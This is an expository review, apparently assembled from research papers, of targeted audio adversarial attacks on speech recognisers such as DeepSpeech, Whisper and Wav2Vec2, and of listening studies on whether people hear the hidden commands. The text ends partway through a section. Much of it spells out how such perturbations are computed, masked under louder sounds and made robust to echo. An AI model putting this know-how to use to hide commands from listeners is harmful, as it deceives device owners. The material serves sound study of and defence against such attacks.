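# When people hear or see the target message of an adversarial example

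## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer about it, usually while people notice little or nothing. Most research concerns images, but the method also works on sound. In a well-known case, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. In one recording, a speaker reads "without the dataset the article is useless", and DeepSpeech transcribes it correctly. A second recording sounds almost the same, but DeepSpeech transcribes it as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The attack's demonstration page, also titled *Audio Adversarial Examples*, calls the difference subtle and tells visitors to listen closely for it. Language Log's *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text* points out that any normal listener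 would still write down the sentence about the dataset.

Now suppose the attacker keeps making the alteration larger. Will people eventually hear a command to open a malicious website too? The answer is trivially yes when the question is put this loosely, so we need a few definitions to make it worth asking.

### The change and its size

A speech recogniser is a program that turns a recording into text. The recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the sound pressure over time. The recogniser DeepSpeech takes 16,000 of these samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so a four-second clip is a list of 64,000 numbers. DeepSpeech cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and outputs a probability for every letter in each frame, so it can produce at most 50 characters per second.

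That list is written x, and a perturbation, written δ, is another list of the same length. The altered recording is x + δ, added sample by sample. If a sample is 1,000 in x and −30 in δ, it is 970 in the altered recording. Images work the same way, with pixel brightness in place of sound pressure.

The original message is the words that people hear in x, and the target message is the words that the attacker wants the recogniser to output. An attack that aims for a particular output is a targeted attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a cat picture. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the picture the label the attacker chose, such as dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than cat. Untargeted attacks on speech are not very interesting, since even a misspelling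 such as "test sentense" would count as a success. They also don't help answer the present question, because they have no target message that people could start to hear.

Two measures of the size of δ, called norms, are common. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the perturbation (3, −4, 0), the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5. The two can differ much more on longer lists. Shifting all 64,000 samples of a clip by 1 gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 253, whereas shifting only one sample by 253 gives 253 on both. A budget is the upper limit that the attacker accepts on one of these norms. With an L-infinity budget of 100, every sample may move by up to 100 in either direction.

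People usually state the size of a sound as a ratio, in decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so a factor of 10 in amplitude is 20 dB and a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peak of δ with the highest peak of x, and their perturbations average −31 dB on this measure. At that level, if the speech peaks at 10,000, the perturbation peaks at about 280. The 95% interval is wide, from −15 dB (about 18% of the speech peak) to −45 dB (about 0.6%).

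Most other work uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power instead of peaks. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, define it as

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta},$$

where P is the mean of the squared samples. The formula in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) looks different, 20 log₁₀ of the L2 norm of the recording over the L2 norm of δ, but it gives the same number, because the length of the clip cancels. At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the power of the original. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and below 0 dB the perturbation is the stronger. The ratio can also serve as a budget: *TransferBreaker* (2026) includes attacks on the recognisers Whisper and Wav2Vec2 at several fixed signal-to-noise ratios, with lower ratios meaning more perceptible noise.

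These figures are easy to misread when comparing papers. Carlini and Wagner divide the perturbation by the original, while the signal-to-noise ratio divides the original by the perturbation, so the sign flips. Their measure also compares peaks, whereas the signal-to-noise ratio compares powers. For an original of (10, 0, 0, 0) and a perturbation of (1, 1, 1, 1), the perturbation is at −20 dB by peaks, but the signal-to-noise ratio is only 14 dB, because the original is silent most of the time and the perturbation never is. The same thing happens with real recordings because speech has pauses.

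### Three boundaries

As the perturbation grows, three different things can happen to a listener, and discussions of whether an attack "fools people" often run them together.

The listener may notice that something has changed. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked people whether single recordings contained any background noise. People said yes for 19% of untouched recordings, 66% of recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's method, and 23% of recordings in which Qin and colleagues had hidden the perturbation under louder parts of the speech. The 19% and 23% figures are statistically indistinguishable. Both attacks made the recogniser output the target every time, so whether people can detect the change has little to do with whether the attack succeeds.

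As a perturbation grows, the listener may eventually lose the original message, but a wide range of noticeable changes leave it intact. Gilmer and colleagues call such changes content-preserving, and separate them from indistinguishable perturbations. In their example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and distorts the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see that the picture is cropped, but they don't mind because they can still watch the fight.

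Tests with ordinary noise give a rough idea of how much noise speech can withstand and still be understood. On a Dutch sentence test described in *NAL-NL2 Prescriptive Targets for Bone Conduction Devices*, young people with normal hearing get half the words right at a signal-to-noise ratio of −5.5 dB, where the noise has about three and a half times the power of the speech. *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss*, which covers tests for South African listeners, reports a halfway point of about −1 dB and cites a typical range of −2 to +2 dB for established tests in other languages. The tests differ in materials and scoring, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But steady noise has to be about as strong as the speech, or stronger, before listeners miss half of the message, and most of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are much weaker than that.

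Finally, the listener may perceive the target message. A listener can lose the original message, or hear a loud perturbation, without perceiving the target. Yakura and Sakuma built attacks to work after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, which takes much stronger perturbations. In one of them, DeepSpeech transcribes a clip of a Bach cello suite as "ok google" at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 dB, so the perturbation is practically as strong as the cello. Of 25 listeners, 48% noticed something abnormal, but none heard the phrase. This has not obviously changed with newer recognisers. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) ran a similar loudspeaker attack on Wav2Vec2 and reports that the perturbation still came across as noise in the recording.

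Between losing the original and perceiving the target there can be a long stretch in which people perceive neither. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, build this possibility into their notation. They write 𝒪(x) for the label that people give to an input x, and they add a "garbage class" ⊥ for inputs that people cannot label at all. For an input with label y, the smallest perturbation that changes what people see is then

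$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

Under this definition, people have to see some other definite thing, so making a clear picture unrecognizable does not count. The question about target messages replaces the condition with a stricter one, 𝒪(x + δ) = t for one chosen target t, so the minimum can only stay the same or go up.

Sometimes there is no unintelligible stretch in between, and people go straight from reporting the original message to reporting the target. The point where their reports switch is then the perceptual boundary. An experiment is needed to find out whether a given series of altered recordings has such a point, because an abrupt switch in the recogniser's output doesn't show that people's reports will switch abruptly too.

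### The trivial answer

If x is the original audio and t is a recording of someone saying the target message, the perturbation δ = t − x always works, because x + δ = t. People hear the target message because none of the original audio remains. The definition of a perturbation allows this.

This solution requires a large δ, though. If the two recordings are unrelated and equally strong, their powers add when one is subtracted from the other, so δ has twice the power of x and the signal-to-noise ratio is about −3 dB. Playing the target more quietly raises the ratio only a little, to at most 0 dB, because δ must still cancel the original.

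Mixing takes less work. It leaves the original unchanged and adds a quieter copy of the target recording, as if a second person were talking in the background. Thomas, Galvin and Fu (2023), in *Effect of relative masker levels on speech recognition in two-talker maskers*, measured how quiet a second voice can be before listeners can no longer follow it. Listeners following a man's voice recognized 50% of its keywords when it was 11.5 dB weaker than another man's voice, and when it was 20.3 dB weaker than a woman's, which is less than a hundredth of her voice's power. They knew to follow the sentence that began with the name "John", and they picked each keyword from a list of ten. Someone who didn't know a second message existed would presumably need it to be louder.

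A mixture also leaves the original perfectly audible, so people can perceive the target and still hear all of the original. Mixing at −20 dB therefore fails if the aim is for people to report the target *instead of* the original.

Images have the same loophole. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, using changes with L2 norms of 19 and 22. Random noise with the same L2 norms leaves the goldfinch and the crab in plain view. The norm is blind to the difference between a new object and a bit of grain. A cleverer distance measure would not come cheap either, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure which always ranks inputs with the same content as closer than inputs with different content is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. (If one had such a measure, one could label any input by looking up its nearest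 labelled neighbour.)

So some perturbations certainly make people hear the target, and two questions remain. The first is how small such a perturbation can be. The mixing figures are a useful yardstick here, because a perturbation is unimpressive if it must be much louder than a background voice saying the target. The second is whether a perturbation computed purely from a machine's responses moves people toward the target at all.

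The second question is the more interesting one. In substitution and mixing, the target comes from a human voice, so it is no surprise that people can hear it. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacker has no recording of the target, only the text of the phrase and the recogniser, and adjusts δ step by step until the recogniser's output matches the text. If people heard "okay google" in the result, they would be picking up something the recogniser had learned about how those words sound.

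If people hear the target even with as much time as they want, the recogniser that outputs it is no longer making a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, and asked whether they had fooled their viewers or changed what the picture showed. They kept the perturbations small enough that an unhurried viewer would still see the original object, and counted any other answer as an error. This approach does not work for larger perturbations, which they note would require a better standard of truth than human labels.

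### Two readings

People disagree about what to expect here because they disagree about why adversarial examples exist.

One view is that machines rely on patterns that mean nothing to a human ear or eye. A network learns these patterns because they predict the right answer in ordinary data (the fragile ones are called non-robust features). If this view is right, a perturbation made of them is noise to people at any volume. As it gets louder, a listener first notices it and then can no longer make out the original, but never hears the target. A famous image example fits this view. A network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Elsayed and colleagues note that when the change is magnified until it is visible, people can make out no meaningful structure in it.

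The opposing view is that people and machines share more than the usual tests reveal. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that writing down what you hear is a very demanding test, and that someone who fails it may still have perceived a good deal. Their listeners could not easily transcribe hidden voice commands that earlier research had described as unintelligible to humans, but did much better when asked to pick which of two clips contained speech or to answer a simple sum. The clips were synthetic speech with many of the cues that help people understand it removed, so the result does not carry over directly to small perturbations of a normal recording. Elsayed and colleagues tested a closer case in vision. When they flashed altered images for a fraction of a second, the perturbations shifted people's choices toward the target.

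The two views predict different results in the range where people report neither message. If the patterns are foreign to people, listeners who have to guess between the target and some other phrase should do no better than chance. If people partly share the patterns, listeners should pick the target more often than chance well before anyone can write it down.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that such a tendency would not show that people and the network draw the line between categories in the same place, because images made to steer a network can also steer people when the two systems overlap only partly.

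## How a perturbation is computed for a target phrase

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack is the starting point for most later work on speech. The attacker can inspect the whole recogniser, including its internal weights, and looks for the smallest δ that changes the transcription to the target phrase t. If C(x + δ) stands for the transcription of the altered recording, the problem is

$$\text{minimise the size of } \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t.$$

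Standard methods can't solve this directly, because a transcription changes in jumps. If the attacker raises one sample by 1, the recogniser will almost certainly output the same text as before, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. The attacker needs a loss, which is a number that falls gradually as the recording gets closer to producing t, even while the output text is still completely wrong. DeepSpeech already has one, because its developers needed it for training.

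### Scoring a phrase without knowing its timing

DeepSpeech's 28 probabilities per frame cover the letters, the space, and a "blank" symbol that stands for no letter. Speakers hold some sounds longer than others, so the right frame for each letter of "okay google" isn't known in advance. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings. Hannun's *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017) explains the technique in detail.

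An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn an alignment into text, one merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. With "–" as the blank, "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Double letters need a blank between them, because otherwise "hello" would become "helo".

The probability of an alignment is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all alignments that collapse to it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

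$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{CTC-Loss}(x,t) = -\log \Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here Π(t) is the set of alignments that collapse to t, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the recogniser assigns to π's symbol in frame i.

Suppose a clip has two frames and the target is "a". The recogniser assigns "a" a probability of 0.5 and the blank 0.3 in the first frame, then "a" 0.4 and the blank 0.5 in the second. Three alignments produce the target: "a a" (0.20), "a –" (0.25) and "– a" (0.12). Their probabilities add up to 0.57, which gives a loss of about 0.56. If a small change to the recording shifts the second frame's probabilities to 0.6 for "a" and 0.3 for the blank, the sum rises to 0.63 and the loss falls to about 0.46. The attacker can see from the loss that the change helped, whatever transcript the recogniser outputs.

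Real clips have too many alignments to list. Hannun puts the number at almost 10⁴⁰ for a text of 50 letters and 100 frames, which is two seconds of audio for DeepSpeech. But a computer can get the exact sum quickly, because two partial alignments that have reached the same letter at the same frame can share the rest of the calculation.

### The objective and the shrinking budget

With this loss, Carlini and Wagner replace the original problem by

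$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation δ. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to that term. The limit τ caps the peak of δ relative to the peak of the original, in decibels.

The program solves this with gradient descent, the same method that adjusts a network's weights during training. The attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the audio instead. It computes how the objective changes with each audio sample, which means 64,000 slopes for a four-second clip, and moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. It repeats this up to 5,000 times. One clip took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

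The repetition is necessary for speech. A single step along the initial slopes is often enough to change an image classifier's answer. When Carlini and Wagner tried this on speech, the loss dropped at first but levelled off before the target appeared. Such a step could still cause untargeted errors.

The budget τ starts large. Each time the program finds a δ that works, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can no longer find a solution. (Minimising the peak directly tends to make the search oscillate around a solution without settling.) The result is the quietest perturbation the search found, though a quieter one may exist.

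Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on 100 clips with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases each, and it succeeded every time, at the average of −31 dB given earlier. They also tried several variants:

| Task | Perturbation peak relative to original |
|---|---|
| Speech to another phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB on average |
| Speech to another phrase, refined loss (explained below) | −38 dB on average |
| Classical music to a phrase | −20 dB on average |
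| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB on average |
| Speech to an empty transcription | below −45 dB |

Longer targets cost more, at roughly 0.1 dB per extra character.

### The target's sound is missing from the objective

The target phrase enters the objective only as a string of letters. The first term depends on the size of δ and the second on the recogniser's letter probabilities. Two perturbations of the same size that produce the same letter probabilities score the same, even if one sounds like a whispered "okay google" and the other like hiss, and the hiss would score better if it were slightly quieter.

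The quietest solution could still sound like the target, because the recogniser was trained on human speech and one sure way to make it print "okay google" is to say "okay google". But two rows of the table suggest that there are quieter ways.

In one attack, the target phrase runs at 50 characters per second. English spoken at an ordinary 150 words per minute comes to around 15 characters per second, so nobody could say the target in the time available, and the perturbation can't be normal speech.

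The other is the attack that produces an empty transcription, which needs by far the weakest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner use it to explain why longer recordings seem easier to attack: the attacker can silence the sounds that aren't needed and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. For example, suppressing three letters would be enough to turn "street" into "set". Such a perturbation adds no part of the target for a person to hear.

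The CTC loss keeps falling after the text is right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already prints "ABCX", lowering the loss still makes the "A" more "A"-like, as Carlini and Wagner put it. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, ran the attack in English and German and noticed that even for changes as small as "can" to "con", the program also worked on the frames that already matched. This does not necessarily make the target clearer to people, because "A-like" here only means that DeepSpeech gives "A" a higher probability, and the size term and the shrinking budget both work against making the target clearer.

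Carlini and Wagner treated the extra pressure as waste and designed a refined loss without it. For a frame that should carry the letter s, it is

$$\ell(y, s) = \max\Big(\max_{s' \neq s} y_{s'} - y_s,\; 0\Big),$$

which is zero as soon as s is ahead of every other symbol. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.) Together with a separate weight for each letter, this cut the average from −31 to −38 dB, so the peak amplitude fell by more than half. The catch is that these perturbations reliably work only if the recogniser takes the most probable symbol in each frame. When it instead compares whole phrases, the output is often close to the target but not exact.

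Some evidence suggests that perturbations alter speech sounds in a regular way. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the same objective to push recordings of 109 speakers toward 16 phrases, and report vowel centralisation (vowels drifting toward a neutral "uh") and consonant substitutions. However, their measurements mostly concern whether software still recognises the speaker, and the phonetic notes in their table describe the target phrases. Even if vowels do drift toward "uh", this makes them less distinct and doesn't bring them closer to the target's vowels.

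An attacker can choose to include the target's sound in an attack. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* attacks programs that clean up noisy speech and output sound instead of text. Its loss is the squared difference between the program's output and a real recording of the target sentence, so the output has to sound like the target. With no limit on δ, recognisers transcribed the output of one such program with 2% of words wrong, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about −2.9 dB. That is close to the −3 dB needed to replace one recording with another, but we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the attacked input contains the target's words, and the loss doesn't require it to.

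### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

The L2 norm and the peak level measure a perturbation the same way throughout a recording, although people hear it more easily in some parts than in others. A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency, which is called frequency masking. Qin and colleagues included frequency masking in the objective of their attack on Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google.

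They first cut the original into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (about an eighth of a second) and compute each window's spectrum, which is the power at each frequency. They then look for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear in silence and stronger than anything else within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match how finely the ear separates frequencies.

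Each masker hides sounds around it up to a level that drops with distance in frequency, and drops faster toward lower frequencies. For example, on a scale where the strongest component of the original is at 96 dB, the formulas of Qin and colleagues imply that an 80 dB peak at 1,000 Hz hides sounds up to about 72 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB one Bark higher (near 1,170 Hz), and 45 dB one Bark lower (near 850 Hz). Adding the power of these thresholds and the threshold of hearing in silence gives the masking threshold θ for every frequency k.

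The perturbation pays a penalty only where its own level p rises above that threshold:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\{\,p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\,\},$$

where K is the number of frequencies. If the peak at 1,000 Hz is the only masker, a 50 dB component of δ costs nothing at 1,170 Hz and adds 5 to the sum at 850 Hz. The full objective is the recogniser's loss plus α times this penalty.

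Minimising both from the start was difficult, so Qin and colleagues first search for a small perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner did. They then remove the limit on its peak and add the penalty, raising α while the attack works and lowering it when the attack fails. The final perturbation may therefore be larger than the first but harder to hear.

A loud sound can also mask a quieter one just before or after it, but the attack uses only frequency masking. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) likewise uses only frequency masking. It applies practically the same penalty to hide perturbations that protect recordings against voice-cloning software.

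In the background-noise test described earlier, people reported noise in the masked recordings hardly more often than in untouched ones. But when people heard the original and the masked version together and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With the unmasked attack, they chose the original 82% of the time.

Masking makes people even less likely to hear the target phrase. If any part of δ carried audible traces of it, the penalty would push that part below the threshold.

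### Surviving noise and echo

The perturbations described so far are fragile. Slight random noise, too weak to affect the transcription of a normal recording, is enough to destroy the target transcription. To make a perturbation survive, the attacker averages the loss over many random distortions r:

$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,\ell(r(x+\delta),\,t)\,\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

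When Carlini and Wagner did this for random noise at −30 dB, the perturbation grew by about 10 dB, or ten times the power. They used a related method to make the perturbation survive MP3 compression, and it grew by about 15 dB.

Qin and colleagues optimised perturbations to work despite echo, using 1,000 simulated rooms of varying size and layout. In 100 further simulated rooms, neither the original attack nor the masked one produced the target phrase. Perturbations optimised for echo succeeded 63% of the time, or 50% with the masking penalty.

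They then repeated the listening test. Only 6% of people heard noise in the clean recordings, while 100% heard it in the echo-proof ones and 83% in the echo-proof ones with masking. So masking helped, but most of the noise remained audible. (The clean recordings did better than in the first test, where 19% of people heard noise in them, probably because obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise as clean. This makes it risky to compare percentages between the two tests.)

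Yakura and Sakuma show the same trade-off within a single run. As their program computed a perturbation for loudspeaker playback, the transcription moved closer to the target phrase while the signal-to-noise ratio fell.

Allowing a larger perturbation δ doesn't necessarily produce one, because the size term in the loss still favours a quiet perturbation if it works. Requiring δ to work under distortion does make it larger, because the recogniser's preference for the target must be strong enough to survive the distortion. Apart from the size term, the loss still contains only letter probabilities, so it doesn't directly reward making the target phrase audible to people.

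Arguably, the result should nevertheless become more speech-like. A pattern that survives a hundred different echoes can't depend on exact sample values, and speech itself survives echo well, so the search may find patterns closer to those that people use. This is plausible, but Qin and colleagues asked their listeners about noise and differences, not words. The cello clip is the only case mentioned so far where listeners could have reported the phrase, and none of them did.

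Protopopov's attack on Wav2Vec2 suggests that robustness may depend on more than the amount of noise. His perturbation produced the exact target in none of ten loudspeaker playbacks when computed without a masking penalty, and in four of ten when computed with a mild one. The second perturbation took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the first, so the longer search may explain the improvement better than the masking does.

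### The same objective on current recognisers

DeepSpeech is long out of date, but the method isn't tied to it. Wav2Vec2 is a newer network that uses CTC when developers train it for transcription, so the old loss applies unchanged. Whisper, from OpenAI, writes its transcription one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and needs no sum over alignments. Its loss is the cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_k \log \Pr(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1},\, x+\delta),$$

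which is small when each token of the target is probable given the tokens before it. Lingvo uses the same kind of loss. The target is again only text.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, state Carlini and Wagner's objective almost exactly as above and use it, with and without masking, on four types of recogniser. The attack without masking produced the exact target for all 100 clips on a model built on Wav2Vec2. It did so for all 100 on two versions of Whisper and for 92 on a third. The signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, was around 18 dB for the Wav2Vec2 model and between 26 and 32 dB for Whisper.

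Other 2026 papers use the same loss in different ways. *GhostPrefix* (2026) covers 13 open recognisers, including Whisper and Wav2Vec2, with CTC or cross-entropy as the loss, but puts its adversarial sound before the speech instead of on top of it. *TransferBreaker* maximises the loss on the *correct* text, which gives an untargeted attack. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) do the same with a network that generates perturbations for live speech. They describe standard gradient-based objectives as typical of recent studies on Whisper and Wav2Vec2.

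The main finding of Pizarro and colleagues shows how narrowly these attacks succeed. They computed perturbations for the Wav2Vec2 model running with 32-bit numbers, then ran the same model with a coarser 16-bit format. Error rates on ordinary speech were nearly identical, at 2.04% and 2.05%, but 83 of the 100 attacked clips no longer gave the exact target. The perturbations that failed after this change in rounding had evidently moved the output only just past the point where the model transcribes the target.

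An attacker who knows about this defence can average the loss over the number formats, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 1 dB on German recordings. Getting past a combined defence that also checks how uncertain the recogniser is about each token took a much stronger perturbation. In the worst case, the segment-averaged signal-to-noise ratio fell to −0.5 dB, meaning the perturbation was about as strong as the speech.

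## What listeners make out in attacked speech

Even an attack that starts from text alone could put audible target words into a recording, and only listeners can tell whether it did. Most listening tests don't check for this. Qin and colleagues asked listeners about noise, and recent papers mostly collect ratings. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), listeners rated the quality of attacked recordings at 3.01, just above the level of 3 that the paper treats as acceptable. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that most perturbations did not significantly affect how 20 participants perceived the speech content. Someone who heard the original clearly and a faint "okay google" behind it could give the same ratings. A few studies are much more useful here because they asked people to write down or pick the words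 they heard.

### Perturbations on top of speech

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough transcription test. The team attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, with perturbations that could exceed the masking threshold by at most 0, 20 or 40 dB. Twenty-two people listened through headphones in a soundproofed chamber, replayed each clip as often as they wanted, and typed the words they understood. Each person heard nine untouched recordings, nine attacked ones, and three clips that contained only the perturbation.

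The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the untouched recordings and 12.61% for the attacked ones. The listeners were not native speakers, and the texts were difficult. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Measured against the hidden target text, it was far above 100%, which is possible because added words count as errors. The only words that matched the target were short, frequent ones such as "is" and "the", which the original sentences also contained.

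The clips with only the perturbation are more informative than the mixture, where a listener could miss target words because the louder original covers them. None of the 22 listeners recognised any speech in the perturbation alone, so these perturbations did not contain intelligible speech that the original drowned out.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, made it easier to report the target by telling their 25 listeners, who were colleagues and friends, to note any words they heard in the background. Each person transcribed one of five versions of a recording: the original, a plain attack like Carlini and Wagner's, an attack with masking, an attack designed to survive echo, and an attack with both features. Everyone transcribed the original sentence correctly. Three people also heard other words. Two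 of them had the version with both features and could not identify the words (one described a kind of echo). The third had the plain attack and wrote "please", the first word of the target phrase "please open the door".

The one "please" could mean that the listener heard a trace of the target. If listeners were split evenly among the four versions, only about five heard the plain attack, so one success isn't negligible. But the plain attack had the weakest perturbations of the four. For this target phrase, its signal-to-noise ratio averaged 24.4 dB, compared with 5.4 dB for the version in which two people heard words they couldn't identify. "Please" is also a fairly likely guess for someone told to listen for hidden words. We can't tell whether the listener faintly heard the word or guessed it without knowing how often people write "please" when the target is something else.

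Two studies of single spoken words collected enough answers for a rough comparison with chance. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a network that recognises one-second commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Their program changed only the lowest 8 bits of each 16-bit audio sample, so no sample moved by more than 255. Twenty-three people labelled 1,500 attacked clips without knowing the original or the target. They gave the original word for 89% of the clips, the target for 0.6%, and something else for 9.4%.

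Someone reported the target in about nine clips. But people mishear short words even without an attack. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong words in the set, each word would have received about 1.1% of all answers. The target received less, so there is no sign that the perturbation made people more likely to report it.

*SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested 200 native English speakers. Each heard 20 clean and 20 attacked clips, could replay them without limit, and chose from a list of ten words that included both the original and the target. They recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the attacked ones, and the paper reports that they gave none of the attacked clips its target label. This result is almost suspiciously good, because 8% errors in 4,000 answers is 320 wrong answers, and about 36 of them would match the target by chance if they were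 spread evenly over the nine other words. Perhaps the paper means the most common answer for each clip, but in either case the target had no visible advantage over the other wrong words.

In both tests, the original word was easy to hear and available as an answer. A listener who hears a clear "yes" with a trace of "no" in it will answer "yes". The results therefore show that the target doesn't replace the original, but they don't rule out that listeners can hear some of the target.

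### Perturbations on top of music

Music avoids part of this problem, because there is no spoken sentence to report instead. The cello clip mentioned earlier was one of six that Yakura and Sakuma tested, with 25 people per clip. Three clips used the cello suite and three used a pop song with vocals, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. People heard each clip three times. After the first playback, they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal. They then learned that the clip contained a voice, and after the second playback they wrote down any words they heard. For the third, they saw eight phrases and could pick one or answer that they weren't sure.

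Nobody heard the target phrase before seeing the list of eight phrases. With the list, for each of four clips, one person picked the right phrase. Two people did for the fifth clip, and nobody did for the sixth. Across the six clips, there were 6 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 104 "not sure". Of the 46 answers that named a phrase, 13% were right, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Listeners' accuracy matched chance, but it is based on only 46 answers. These are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 26%, so listeners could have been right twice as often as chance without this test reliably showing it. Another 104 of the 150 responses were "not sure". People who aren't sure can still guess better than chance, but this option meant they didn't have to guess.

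The highest rate of recognised targets comes from *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), which hides commands in songs. When the attacked clips were played over loudspeakers, listeners called 71.58% of them noisy and 13.16% normal, and reported background speech in the remaining 15.26%. Those who reported speech had to write down what they heard, then listen and try again. They correctly identified the command in 3.68% of all cases, or roughly a quarter of those in which they had reported speech.

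This is clearly more than nothing, but the attack starts its perturbation from a quietened recording of the spoken command, some of which may have remained audible. The result is therefore more like mixing two voices than like an attack that starts from text alone.

### Hidden voice commands

A different kind of attack starts without an original sentence or song, so the entire clip is the target. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tried to make sounds that would trigger commands on a phone but that its owner would take for noise. They used two methods, which later descriptions tend to confuse.

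One method starts with a normal spoken command from a text-to-speech program. A second program, the "audio mangler", reduces each short stretch of sound to a few numbers of the kind that recognisers use, then converts these back into audio. This removes details that people rely on but the recogniser doesn't need. Online workers understood 41% of the mangled commands overall, though the results varied a lot between phrases. They understood "OK Google" in 22% of cases, "turn on airplane mode" in 24%, and "call 911" in 94%, which was higher than the 87% for the normal version of "call 911".

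The other method uses no recording but requires full knowledge of the recogniser, in this case CMU Sphinx, an older system without a neural network. The program looks up the phonemes (speech sounds) of the target phrase. Sphinx stores typical values of the sound features it uses for the beginning, middle and end of each phoneme. The program uses gradient descent to search for audio that matches these values, one frame at a time. It keeps every phoneme as short as possible, at around four frames, or 40 milliseconds, compared with perhaps a dozen frames in normal speech. This shortening makes the phrase harder for people to understand but has fairly little effect on Sphinx.

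The often-quoted figure of 0% is for this second method. Four of the researchers compared 377 transcriptions with the actual commands and judged that only one had the same meaning. For normal speech, 74% of transcriptions did. In another test, people heard the clip between two phrases spoken by a human, and only 24% tried to transcribe it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that most listeners did not believe it was speech.

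The 0% depends on the scoring. When scored by phonemes instead of meaning, 37 of the same 377 transcriptions, or 10%, had at least half of the command right, so some people caught a good part of it without understanding it. *ALIF* (2024), which describes a more recent attack of a similar kind, also reports poor intelligibility, based on transcriptions and ratings from 20 volunteers.

### Five tests that don't require transcription

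Lepori and Firestone suspected that transcription misses most of what listeners perceive. They made new clips with the program for the second method, whose clips Carlini and colleagues had found harder to understand. In a transcription test, people got 0.6% of the new clips right after one play and none with unlimited plays. They would probably have had little trouble with the phrases in ordinary synthetic speech, which other listeners transcribed correctly 97% and 99.1% of the time.

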